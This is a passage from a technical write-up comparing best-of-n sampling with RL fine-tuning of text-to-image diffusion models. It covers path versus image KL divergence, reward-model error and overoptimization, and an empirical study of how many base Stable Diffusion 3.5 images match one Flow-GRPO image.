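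Real text breaks these assumptions, and images break them more clearly. The parts of a picture depend on one another, and a sum over separate patches cannot capture whether a cube is to the left of a ball. The required n is also impractically large. With 1,000 symbols and a limit of 0.01 nats each, it is e^10, or about 22,000. Even then, a small divergence per symbol can add up to a large total, since 0.01 nats over 1,000 symbols is 10 nats. This theorem gives no reason to expect equivalence on images.

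Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks that did not involve long sequences. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These results are encouraging, but random rewards may not resemble a trained reward model's scores.

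Mroueh's bound on the same divergence for finite n requires only a reward with a limited range, not a sequence, but it is too loose to help. At n = 16, it is at least 13 nats, several times the distance between best-of-16 and the base model, and it gets looser as n grows.

### What carries over to images, and what stays open

Of these results, only the limit theorem of Yang and colleagues relies on tokens. The best-of-n density requires n independent draws from one distribution and a score for each. The tilted distribution requires a base distribution and a reward. A diffusion model gives an individual image a density rather than a probability, but the derivations use ratios between two distributions, which still exist.

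Several papers make this generality explicit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the best-of-n multiplier as a ratio of densities relative to an arbitrary base distribution. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026), a paper about diffusion sampling, proves that the tilted distribution is the optimum on any space where probabilities can be defined, provided the average of e^(r/β) is finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper limit. Beirami and colleagues say that Mroueh's extension of their KL bound covers diffusion models.

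In practice, the draws may not be independent, for instance if an image service starts all n candidates from slightly altered copies of one noise sample. The candidates then look alike, and best-of-16 behaves like best-of-n with a smaller n. With a continuous picker, this shows up as a win rate clearly below 94% when the picker scores the selected images against fresh base images.

The near-optimality theorems compare best-of-n with an ideal optimum, which no real RL run is guaranteed to reach. Training stops after a finite number of steps, one network has to handle all prompts, and many runs on image models use a weak KL penalty or none. A trained model can therefore do worse than best-of-n at the same KL. Its win rate at that KL can be at most one percentage point higher than best-of-n's, if the same scorer both picks the best sample and judges the wins.

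A trained model can also move much farther from the base model than best-of-n can. With 64 samples, best-of-n moves only 3.2 nats in KL divergence, and being near the optimum at that distance doesn't show how it compares with an RL-tuned model at 30 nats. The theorems show that best-of-n is a strong choice for a small shift from the base model, but not whether a small shift is enough for the task.

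KL is also a poor guide to compute. Gui and colleagues concede that comparing best-of-n with trained models is "not fully fair" because best-of-n needs more sampling. Beirami and colleagues analyse another method, rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing samples until one scores above a fixed threshold. It wins against the base model more often than best-of-n does at equal average compute, but less often at equal KL. With the threshold at the top sixteenth of the base model's outputs, it needs 16 draws on average and wins 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but its KL is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. With a lower threshold that brings its KL down to 1.84, it wins only 92% of the time.

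### Coverage and an imperfect reward

All the results so far take the reward as given and show how efficiently each method raises the picker's score, but people care about quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyzes what happens to true quality when the reward model is wrong. Its theorems cover any sampler whose outputs a program can score, so they apply to image generators as well as language models.

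The analysis depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the outputs one wants. The coverage coefficient, C, compares the base model with a target distribution of good images. It is the ratio of an image's density under the target to its density under the base model, averaged over images drawn from the target. A larger C means poorer coverage. If the base model is correct once in 50 images, and the target contains only correct images in the same proportions as the base model makes them, the ratio is 50 for every image in the target, so C is 50.

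The other quantity is ε², the reward model's average squared error on the base model's own samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection or training method, there are cases in which true quality falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

On a quality scale from 0 to 1, with C = 50 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.09. A better reward model or a better base model would remove it, but more sampling would not.

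For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall by a sum of two terms. Leaving out constant factors, and with quality again between 0 and 1, these are

C × ln(1/ε) / n + ε × √n

As n grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good image, and the second term rises because they also include more images on which the picker is badly wrong. Huang and colleagues show that this rise does occur in the worst case and is not just an artifact of the proof.

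A small average error can hide such images. Suppose that one image in 400 contains a worthless texture, which the picker gives a perfect score of 1, and that the picker scores every other image correctly. Its average squared error is 1/400, so ε is 0.05, and it would look excellent in a test on ordinary samples. Best-of-16 returns the texture 4% of the time, best-of-400 returns it 63% of the time, and best-of-2,000 returns it 99% of the time. As n grows, the average score rises but the images get worse.

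Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n does not always reach the limit set by coverage and reward error. It comes close when no image's ratio of target probability to base-model probability is far above the average. The target of correct images meets this condition because the ratio is 50 for every correct image, but a target that strongly favours a few rare images does not. This suggests that best-of-n is better suited to requests such as "the right number of objects" than to a search for one exceptional picture.

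This failure is not by itself an argument for RLHF. Huang and colleagues note that the tilted distribution can also miss the limit, whatever the value of β, because it too can put great weight on an image that the reward model overrates. They propose another selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which caps the extra weight given to a high score and sets that cap separately from n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with n under best-of-n but levelled off under their rule.

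In related work, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the randomness in soft best-of-n reduces overoptimization, mainly when the reward model is poor. Both alternatives use only samples and their scores, so a team could run either on an image generator without changing the model. Both still need a separate judge, because someone has to set how much weight the rule gives the score, and the right setting depends on an error that can't be measured from the picker's own scores.

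## Measure how far a tuned image model has moved

The claim that best-of-n reaches a given reward with less KL divergence than RL makes sense only if we measure the same kind of KL for both. For best-of-n, the image KL (the divergence between two distributions of finished images) is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so n alone is enough to place it on a plot of reward against KL. For a tuned language model, developers estimate KL by summing the log-ratios of the token probabilities in each answer and averaging over answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, plots reward against this KL for two RL algorithms, varying the strength of the KL penalty to get a range of points.

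The token sum works for language models because an answer contains every token the model drew, whereas a finished image doesn't contain the noisy latents that led to it. The same sum over a diffusion model's denoising steps therefore gives the path KL, the divergence between two models' distributions over whole denoising paths. The path KL is never smaller than the image KL and can be far larger, so plotting the two on one axis can make best-of-n look better than it is at raising reward for a given KL.

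### The KL of a denoising path

A sampler that adds noise draws each new latent from a normal distribution around a mean that the network computes. Suppose that the base and tuned models start a step from the same latent, use the same noise variance s², and compute the means m_base and m_tuned. The log-ratio of their probabilities for a new latent x is

(‖x − m_base‖² − ‖x − m_tuned‖²) / (2s²)

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all d numbers in the latent. When the tuned model draws x, the second squared distance averages d × s², which is just the noise. The first averages d × s² + ‖m_tuned − m_base‖². The noise cancels, which leaves the KL of one step:

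‖m_tuned − m_base‖² / (2s²)

The probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the path KL is the sum of the per-step KL terms, averaged over paths from the tuned model. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) derives this sum from the chain rule for KL, and *Flow-GRPO* uses the same per-step formula in its penalty.

To estimate the path KL, a team runs the tuned model with a noisy sampler, also runs the base network at every latent along the path, and compares the two means. The full log-ratio along a path also contains a random term, but *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) drops it because it averages to zero. Averaging only the squared differences between the means estimates the same KL with less sampling noise.

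The path KL splits into two parts:

path KL = image KL + average KL between the two models' paths to the same image

The second part can't be negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the image KL. *From Score Approximation to Distribution Approximation in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this bound.

A generator that produces one number in two steps shows how loose the bound can be. The base model starts at 0 and adds unit-variance Gaussian noise twice. Tuning shifts the first step by +1 and the second by −1. Each shift contributes 1²/2 = 0.5 nats, so the path KL is 1 nat. But the shifts cancel, so both models' final numbers have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, and the image KL is zero.

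If tuning instead adds +1 to both steps, the path KL is still 1 nat. The final mean is 2 and the variance is 2, so the image KL is also 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 nat. A path KL of 1 nat can therefore accompany any image KL from 0 to 1 nat. With shifts of +5 and −5, the path KL would be 25 nats and the image KL would still be zero.

### What happens as the step noise shrinks

The noise variance is in the denominator of the step formula, so the path KL depends on the sampler as well as on the two networks. In *Flow-GRPO*, the time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the image), and the noise has size σ = a × √(t/(1 − t)), where developers choose the noise level a. For a step of length Δt, its formula becomes

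step KL = ½ × (a/2 + 1/a)² × (1 − t)/t × ‖v_tuned − v_base‖² × Δt

where v_tuned and v_base are the predicted velocities. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives a formula for the image KL of flow models, and in the same notation it is

image KL = the sum over small steps of (1 − t)/t × average ‖v_tuned − v_base‖² × Δt

This second formula assumes that each network predicts exactly the right velocity for the images its own model makes. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) gives an equivalent result for diffusion models in terms of scores, the gradients of the log-density of noised images. If this assumption holds and the steps are many and small, the path KL is the image KL multiplied by ½ × (a/2 + 1/a)².

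| Noise level a | Path KL as a multiple of the image KL |
|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.13 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 50.5 |
| 0 (ODE sampler) | no limit |

*Flow-GRPO* tested noise levels from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that 0.7 gave the most accurate text rendering. Lowering the noise from 0.7 to 0.1 raises the path KL between the same two networks by a factor of 32, although in theory their images stay the same. Changing the type of sampler has a similar effect. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes two noisy samplers for one flow model, each with its own normal distribution at every step.

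At a = 1.41, or √2, the bound is exact for two ideal models. *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general condition, which is that both models' paths look as if the same noising process had produced them from finished images. The paths to any given image then have the same distribution under both models, so the second part of the path KL is zero. RL doesn't guarantee this because it rewards good final images, not accurate denoising of them. A tuned model can therefore have cancelling shifts like the +1 and −1 above. One test is to sample the tuned model with and without step noise. If the pass rates clearly differ, and more steps don't remove the difference, the network isn't an exact denoiser and the multiples in the table don't apply.

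Image services mostly use ODE samplers, for which the path KL is useless because any real tuning makes it infinite. For example, if a base model returns its starting noise z unchanged and a tuned model returns −z, both produce a standard normal distribution, so the image KL is zero. But the base model almost never maps z to −z, so the path KL is infinite.

A team with such a model has two ways to estimate the image KL. The one that needs less compute uses the velocity formula. It draws images from the tuned model with any sampler, mixes each with noise at a random t, runs both networks on the result, and averages the weighted squared differences. The estimate is finite, but it assumes that both networks predict the velocity exactly. Classifier-free guidance, which pushes each prediction further towards the prompt, makes that assumption even less accurate, because the guided velocity is generally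 not the exact velocity for the images it produces.

The other way computes each image's probability density under both models by following the ODE backwards to the starting noise. *KLIP* (2026) uses an existing implementation of this calculation as a baseline for detecting unusual images. The calculation works with guidance and doesn't assume exact networks, but it needs the divergence of the velocity field (how fast the flow spreads nearby latents apart) at every step. *Flow-GRPO* gives this requirement as a reason to avoid deterministic sampling during RL. For a latent with tens of thousands of numbers, programs usually estimate the divergence from random directions, and the resulting random error can be larger than the small difference between the two large log-densities.

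Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compared likelihood estimates as training signals. One kind of estimate adds fresh noise to the finished image and measures how well the network predicts the velocity. Using it, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as with *Flow-GRPO*'s path-based method. Not every estimate of this kind measures KL, though. Choi and colleagues also tried weightings other than (1 − t)/t, such as equal weight at every t, and a squared velocity difference with equal weights is not in nats.

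### The starting noise

Best-of-n and fine-tuning change different parts of the generator. With an ODE sampler, each starting noise leads to one image. Best-of-n keeps that mapping but favors noises that lead to high-scoring images. A fine-tuned model still starts from ordinary Gaussian noise but maps it to different images.

Best-of-n selects on the finished image alone, so it doesn't change the distribution of paths to any given image. Its path KL therefore equals its image KL with any sampler. For a tuned model, the two generally differ.

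*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can also change what RL learns. The usual penalty compares the two models' paths from the same starting noise. Using promising noises more often, as best-of-n does, would produce good images with less divergence from the original model, but fine-tuning can't change how often each noise is drawn. The optimum under this penalty therefore differs from the tilted distribution, which is the optimum when the penalty is on the image KL. The paper calls this the initial value function bias.

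The earlier example of the cat and the chair illustrates the bias. Suppose two starting noises are equally common. The base model puts the cat on the chair 90% of the time from noise A and 10% of the time from noise B, so the overall rate is 50%. With β = 0.5, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds by 7.4 for each noise separately. The rate rises to 98.5% from A and 45.1% from B, which averages 72%, compared with 88% under the tilted distribution.

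The tuned model's path KL is 0.23 nats, while its image KL is 0.10. Best-of-2 puts the cat on the chair 75% of the time at 0.13 nats by either measure. On a plot that uses the tuned model's path KL, best-of-2 has higher accuracy and lower KL. That advantage disappears if the plot uses image KL, because with only two possible outputs, all methods that raise the pass rate lie on the same curve.

The bias gets worse with less step noise. If A always leads to a cat on the chair and B never does, the penalized optimum still has a cat on the chair in 50% of images. This is why, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out, naive KL-penalized fine-tuning of a noiseless sampler has no effect. Language models don't have this problem because they don't start from a noise variable that influences the whole answer.

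Their remedy is to tune with a memoryless noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. This schedule is a = √2 in *Flow-GRPO*'s notation, and its noise is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. In the example, the base model would then put a cat on the chair half the time from either starting noise, and tuning would raise both rates to 88%. At that optimum, the path KL also equals the image KL, because the log-ratio of any path depends only on the reward of its final image.

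Developers need this schedule only for tuning. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, among the samplers they consider, only this schedule lets a tuned model produce the tilted distribution regardless of how much step noise the sampler adds afterwards, including none. DDPM, an early diffusion sampler, already follows it in the limit of many steps. Flow models and the later sampler DDIM usually add no noise, so developers have to convert them for tuning. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the training loss to other schedules, but the memoryless schedule is the one that cancels the bias.

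*Flow-GRPO* doesn't meet the conditions of this theorem. At a = 0.7, its noise variance is about a quarter of the memoryless variance, and it trains with only 10 steps. Its tuned model may still be excellent, but the theorem doesn't justify treating that model's ODE samples as the RLHF optimum. A team can check its setup by running the training sampler on the base model many times from each of several starting noises. If the pass rate varies between noises by more than chance would explain, the images still depend on the starting noise, and tuning can inherit the bias.

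### What image papers measure

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) wanted to penalize the image KL when tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with *DPOK*, an early RL method for text-to-image models. The image KL has no known closed form, so they penalized the sum of the step KLs, which they proved is an upper bound on it when both models start from the same Gaussian noise. This sum, the path KL, is a safe penalty because keeping it small guarantees a small image KL. It is much weaker as a measurement, since a large path KL doesn't show that the images have changed much.

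In *Flow-GRPO*, training with GenEval's detector as the reward reached the same GenEval score with and without the penalty. On other prompts, DeQA, an automatic image-quality score, fell from 4.07 for the base model to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences, quality scores held up without the penalty, but different seeds produced nearly identical pictures.

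*Flow-GRPO* also reports that the KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because training with the penalty eventually reached the same reward as training without it and produced better images. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for text, but they tracked only the gold reward that the proxy imitated, while *Flow-GRPO* also checked qualities that the GenEval reward ignores. The image result is good evidence for using a penalty, but it doesn't measure the KL distance between the original model and the tuned model as users run it, because the penalty applies to the noisy 10-step training sampler and users normally get images from a 40-step ODE sampler.

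*Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) estimates the path KL from the weights. For LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, it approximates the path KL as a quadratic function of the weight change, so doubling the change quadruples the estimate. The approximation assumes that the tuned model's paths stay close to the base model's, which is doubtful after a large gain in accuracy.

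Some papers drop KL for images altogether. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, which applies best-of-n repeatedly during denoising, computed the KL for a toy problem with two-dimensional data but called it intractable for images. For those they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets of features:

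FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID works for best-of-n, tuned models and every sampler, because it needs only images. It is not in nats, so a team can't use n to calculate how far best-of-n has moved and has to measure that too. FID also needs many images. Singh and colleagues generated 50 per combination of prompt and reference image, far too few to estimate the covariance of the usual 2,048 features without pooling the sets. But pooling across prompts can hide the fact that a model makes almost the same picture every time for each prompt.

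Diversity scores detect that collapse. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) plots reward against the average difference between images of the same animal, measured with features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. PPO had the lowest diversity on all four animals, and a variant called LOOP raised both reward and diversity as it used more samples. But diversity measures only spread, so it can miss a large move away from the base model. For example, a tuned model that replaced its photographs with equally varied cartoons would have the same diversity as before.

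*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a KL penalty with two diversity scores and several scores of how well images match their prompts. Together, these are more informative than any one alone. However, the paper's objective discounts the KL terms of some steps, so the discounted sum can be smaller than the path KL and is no longer an upper bound on the image KL.

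In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trace a whole curve from one tuned model. Their sampler adds w times the difference between the tuned and base velocities to the base velocity, so w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 the tuned one. They argue that if the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution for β, other values of w give the tilted distribution for β/w, and they checked this on a one-dimensional example. The method is convenient for varying the strength of tuning, but w is not a KL value, and an RL run that stopped early or has the starting-noise bias doesn't meet the assumption that the model has reached the tilted distribution.

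Even a perfectly measured image KL would need careful interpretation, because many small changes unrelated to the reward can dominate it, much as changes of wording do in text. A latent for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 65,536 numbers. If these were independent with unit variance and tuning shifted the mean of each by only 0.05, the image KL would be 65,536 × 0.05²/2, or about 82 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of about e^83 to reach the same KL.

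### Signs of a misleading reward–KL plot

Plotting path KL instead of image KL shifts the RL curve to the right, which makes best-of-n look better. To detect this, a team can recompute the RL points at another sampler noise level, with enough steps that the images stay about the same. The image KL should then barely change, so if the points move a long way, much of the gap between the curves comes from the sampler.

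Errors in the other direction come from averaging where the formula requires a sum. *Flow-GRPO*'s training objective averages the step penalties, which with 10 steps gives a tenth of the path KL. A script that also averages over the 65,536 numbers in the latent would report a path KL of 82 nats as about 0.0001, which would put the RL curve too far to the left.

Any yes/no test on the images can expose such an error, because the image KL can't be smaller than the KL between the two models' pass rates. On GenEval's prompts about position, *Flow-GRPO* raised the pass rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 24% to 99%. The image KL on those prompts is therefore at least

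0.99 × ln(0.99/0.24) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.76) ≈ 1.36 nats

According to the formula, best-of-n moves this far when n is between 9 and 10. A plot that put this model at 0.1 nats on those prompts would be wrong. The lower bound works for every sampler without access to the networks, but it can't confirm a large KL. With 1,000 base images, a team can't detect a pass rate below about 1 in 1,000, which limits the bound to roughly 7 nats.

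The earlier limit on win rates provides a similar check when the same continuous scorer is used to pick and judge images. At the same image KL, a model's win rate can exceed that of best-of-n by only about one percentage point. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at 0.64 nats, so if an RL-tuned model appears to win 90% of the time there, the plot understates its KL. The check doesn't detect overstated KL, so a plot that passes may still have path KL on its axis.

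The two methods may also have different reference models. Bhatnagar ran best-of-n on the base model at a guidance scale of 7, which worked best in preliminary tests, while *Flow-GRPO* samples the base model at 4.5. The formula in n would give the distance from the model at 7, but a KL for the tuned model would normally be measured from the model at 4.5. Bhatnagar's comparison avoids this problem by counting how many base images are worth one image from the tuned model, instead of using KL.

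## Count how many base images match one RL image

The exchange rate is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the base model is as accurate as one image from the RL-tuned model. Measuring it requires only finished images and a way to judge them, with no KL estimate. Bhatnagar measured it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the public *Flow-GRPO* version of the same model. With a perfect picker, 7.5 base images matched one RL image. With a picker that a service could run, 16 base images were still less accurate than one RL image. Nearly all of that shortfall came from prompts that ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another.

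### How *Flow-GRPO* trains on a checkable reward

*Flow-GRPO* applies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm from work on language models, to flow models. For each prompt, the current model makes a group of images, and a reward function scores each finished image. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If four images earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the first image more probable and those that produced the others less probable. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict rewards, because it uses the group's average as the baseline.

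Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Omni*, write the objective for one output as

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

where A is the advantage and ρ is the output's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good output by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain. *Flow-GRPO* computes ρ for each denoising step from the normal distributions of its noisy sampler.

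If every image in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no reward signal for that update. Suppose a model draws a correct image once in 100 tries and the reward is pass/fail. There is an 85% chance that all 16 images in a group of 16 fail. GRPO therefore learns mostly from prompts that the model already gets right sometimes, although what it learns can carry over to harder prompts.

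### Prompts, settings, picker and judges

A fair count needs prompts that the RL-tuned model was not trained on. Bhatnagar tested 398 such prompts. Of these, 258 describe harder combinations of objects that the GenEval detector can recognise, such as three books and four bottles. The other 140 include objects it can't recognise, such as a crown or a pretzel. All 398 follow GenEval's sentence patterns, which the model was trained on.

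The base model also needs suitable sampling settings, since Nakano and colleagues found in *WebGPT* that tuning them closed much of RL's apparent lead. Bhatnagar tried four guidance scales on 87 separate prompts and chose 7, which gave the highest best-of-16 accuracy. The best setting can depend on the picker, and a scale of 2.5 did better with a perfect picker and n = 32. Choosing between 7 and *Flow-GRPO*'s 4.5 made little difference to the exchange rate, which with a perfect picker was 7.5 at one scale and 7.2 at the other.

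The vision-language picker was InternVL3.5-8B. An image counted as correct only if it passed two judges. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model from another family, which answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. The other applied GenEval's rules to the objects found by OWLv2, a detector that was not used to train the generators.

Bhatnagar checked the set-up before the main test. The GenEval scores were within 0.03 of the published ones. The judges were reliable for counts up to five but not for six or seven, so no prompt includes more than five of any object. A person looked at 50 images that both judges had passed and found them all correct.

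A study with several pickers, judges and values of n can produce many answers, so it matters that the researcher chooses the main test before seeing any results. Bhatnagar's plan fixed n at 16, along with the picker, the question given to it, the rule for correctness and a single main test. The plan is a time-stamped file in a private repository, which is harder for outsiders to verify than an entry in a public registry.

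Each model made 32 images per prompt. Drawing one random set of 16 from them would add noise to the result, so Bhatnagar calculated the average over all possible sets. In the earlier example of the cube and the ball, the picker scored four images 0.88, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.31. Suppose that only the second and third of these are correct. There are six possible pairs. The top image wins in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so best-of-2 is correct in three cases out of six. In general, with m stored images, the one that the picker ranks at position j wins with probability

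C(m − j, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In this example, best-of-4 always returns the wrong top image, while a perfect picker would succeed in five of the six pairs.

### The exchange rate with a perfect picker

A single base image was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a single RL image for 68.0%. A perfect picker choosing among n base images reached 68.0% between n = 7 and n = 8, which gives an exchange rate of 7.5 base images per RL image (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The rate was 6.3 under the detector judge alone and 4.0 under the vision-language judge alone.

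The exchange rate can be high even when the base model is often correct. On the prompts with new objects, the rate was 22.4, although one base image was correct 67.1% of the time. One RL image was correct for 92.8% of those prompts, and the base model needed many draws to gain the last few points toward that level.

This perfect picker relies only on the automatic judges' verdicts. When people judged its picks from eight base images, the picks scored 9.3 points below one RL image. The labellers then looked through up to eight base images for each prompt themselves until they found a correct one. They found one for 79.1% of the prompts, exactly the share of RL images that people called correct. By human judgment, the exchange rate is therefore also about eight.

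The evidence for that last figure is weaker than for the rest. One person saw the base images for a prompt one after another, but saw each RL image among images for other prompts. This difference may have favored the base model. The labellers also finished most of this part after the date the plan had set for the analysis.

### Best-of-16 with a picker that a service can run

With practical pickers, best-of-16 fell short of one RL image.

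| Method | Correct according to both judges (%) |
|---|---|
| One base image | 41.2 |
| Best-of-16, PickScore as picker | 46.5 |
| Best-of-16, CLIPScore as picker | 47.2 |
| Best-of-16, vision-language picker | 58.8 |
| One RL image | 68.0 |
| Best-of-16, perfect picker | 75.6 |

The planned test compared the vision-language picker's 58.8% with RL's 68.0%, a gap of 9.3 points before rounding (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling n from 16 to 32 raised best-of-n only to 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so over all prompts the picker's mistakes lowered the score more than a lack of good images did.

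Choosing images with PickScore gained only about five points over a single base image, even though PickScore was trained on human preferences, like the reward models in the language experiments. People may prefer an attractive image with four bottles to a dull one with the three that the prompt asked for. A preference model can therefore choose poorly when the judge checks facts about the image.

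In the language experiments, the same reward model trained the RL model and picked the best-of-n answers. The closest equivalent here uses the GenEval reward as the picker, which is possible only for the 258 prompts with known objects. On those prompts, best-of-16 was correct 43.2% of the time with the GenEval reward and 46.0% with the vision-language picker, compared with 54.6% for one RL image. This is evidence that best-of-n at a moderate n does not always match RL when both use the same reward. GenEval's reward is a fixed check, though, so the result is less informative about learned rewards.

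People saw a smaller gap than the automatic judges did. In a first check, they judged the best-of-16 image correct for 70.4% of the prompts and the RL image correct for 75.9%, a difference of 5.5 points. A second check, with new random sets from the same stored images, found a difference of 6.5 points. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. The first check was not in the original plan, but the second had its own plan, written before its sets were drawn.

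A small human check can easily miss a gap of this size. Before the two larger checks, a labeller compared the methods on 80 prompts and found best-of-16 only 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. A team that labels 80 pairs and finds no clear difference still can't rule out a five-point lead for either method.

A bigger picker may help. In the second check, people found the choices of a 38-billion-parameter version 4.3 points better than the 8-billion-parameter picker's. This left best-of-16 only 2.3 points behind RL, a gap that could be due to chance. But when Bhatnagar used the automatic judges and averaged over all sets of 16 images, the larger picker was less than one point better, so part of the improvement people found may have been luck in the one set they saw.

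### Prompts that ask for a position

The average gap combines two very different results. The table gives the human-judged accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one RL image, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean RL was better.

| Who picks, and from how many base images | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B picker, 16 images, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
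| 8B picker, 16 images, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B picker, 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker, 8 images | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker, 32 images | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The base model matched or beat RL in every row on prompts without a position, but on position prompts it was far behind, no matter who did the picking. The rows are not independent, because they use the same prompts and stored images and mostly the same two labellers. Bhatnagar noticed the split in the first check and named it in the plans for later ones, so it was not found only by searching through the results.

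The overall exchange rate of 7.5 hides this split. According to the automatic judges, the base model needed 3.9 images to match one RL image on prompts that don't specify a position, but even 32 weren't enough on prompts that do. The two methods tied overall at an n of about 8 only because the base model's lead on the first group offset its deficit on the second.

The result for a particular service will therefore depend on what its users ask for. If s is the share of prompts that ask for a position, the first human check implies that the accuracy of best-of-16 minus that of one RL image is roughly

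2.2 × (1 − s) − 36.7 × s

The methods are about equal at s = 5%. RL leads by almost 6 points at s = 20%, which is close to the share in the test set, and by about 17 points at s = 50%. The break-even share is about 6% by the first check and 4% by the second. These figures are rough because the small lead on prompts without a position was indistinguishable from zero in both checks.

Best-of-n fails on positions mostly because the base model rarely draws the right layout. For prompts that combine a position with colours, the automatic judges marked a perfect picker's choice from 32 base images correct 58.3% of the time, against 73.4% for one RL image. A better picker can't close that gap, and the base model still failed on a few prompts after generating far more images.

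Best-of-16 did better than RL on prompts that ask for two kinds of object in given numbers. People judged its images correct 36.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for RL. The RL-tuned model had trained on counting only one kind of object at a time. Bhatnagar suggests this as a possible reason but did not test it.

The split also shows how far real RL can be from the theoretical optimum. With a pass/fail reward and a fixed β, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor, e^(1/β), for every prompt. Bhatnagar found that RL multiplied the odds by about six on average, but the factor varied widely between prompts. Sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. A uniform factor of six would have given the RL model 61.5% accuracy, but its actual accuracy was 68.0%. This is not an exact test, because the judges differ from the training reward, but it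 suggests that training did more than reweight the base model's images evenly by their reward. The theorems about best-of-n and the tilted distribution don't predict that extra gain.

### How the judge can change the winner

In the planned comparison, best-of-16 scored 9.6 points below RL using the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points above RL using the vision-language judge alone. This disagreement suggests that at least one judge scores the two methods unevenly, and human labels on the images from the first check show how.

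| Judge | Correct images passed, best-of-16 / RL (%) | Wrong images passed, best-of-16 / RL (%) | Best-of-16 minus RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | −5.5 |
| Detector | 78.9 / 89.7 | 13.6 / 9.4 | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 95.0 / 95.0 | 34.7 / 18.8 | +0.5 |
| Both must pass | 77.9 / 87.4 | 11.0 / 7.3 | −10.1 |

The share of images that a judge passes is

correct share × pass rate for correct images + wrong share × pass rate for wrong images

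The detector judge passes about 60% of best-of-16 images (0.704 × 0.789 + 0.296 × 0.136) and about 70% of RL images (0.759 × 0.897 + 0.241 × 0.094). It therefore roughly doubles the true gap, mainly by rejecting more of the base model's correct images. The vision-language judge passes about 77% of each because it passes more of the wrong best-of-16 images, which cancels RL's real lead.

The detector judge's error was largest on prompts with colours, where it passed correct RL images about 21 points more often than correct best-of-16 images. The difference was about 5 points on other prompts. This judge uses the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, so RL had trained the model to satisfy it. The shared classifier explains only part of the difference, because results were still uneven with another classifier. Object size was not the cause, since the RL model drew smaller objects, which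 the judges pass less often.

The vision-language judge's error comes from how the images were selected. The picker, also a vision-language model, preferred each best-of-16 image to 15 others, so any mistake in that image is likely to be one that such models overlook. In one example, a mouse was lying in a bowl when the prompt required a different position. Two other vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, also passed the picker's mistakes. Testing a judge on random images would not reveal this problem, because it appears only in images that a similar model has selected.

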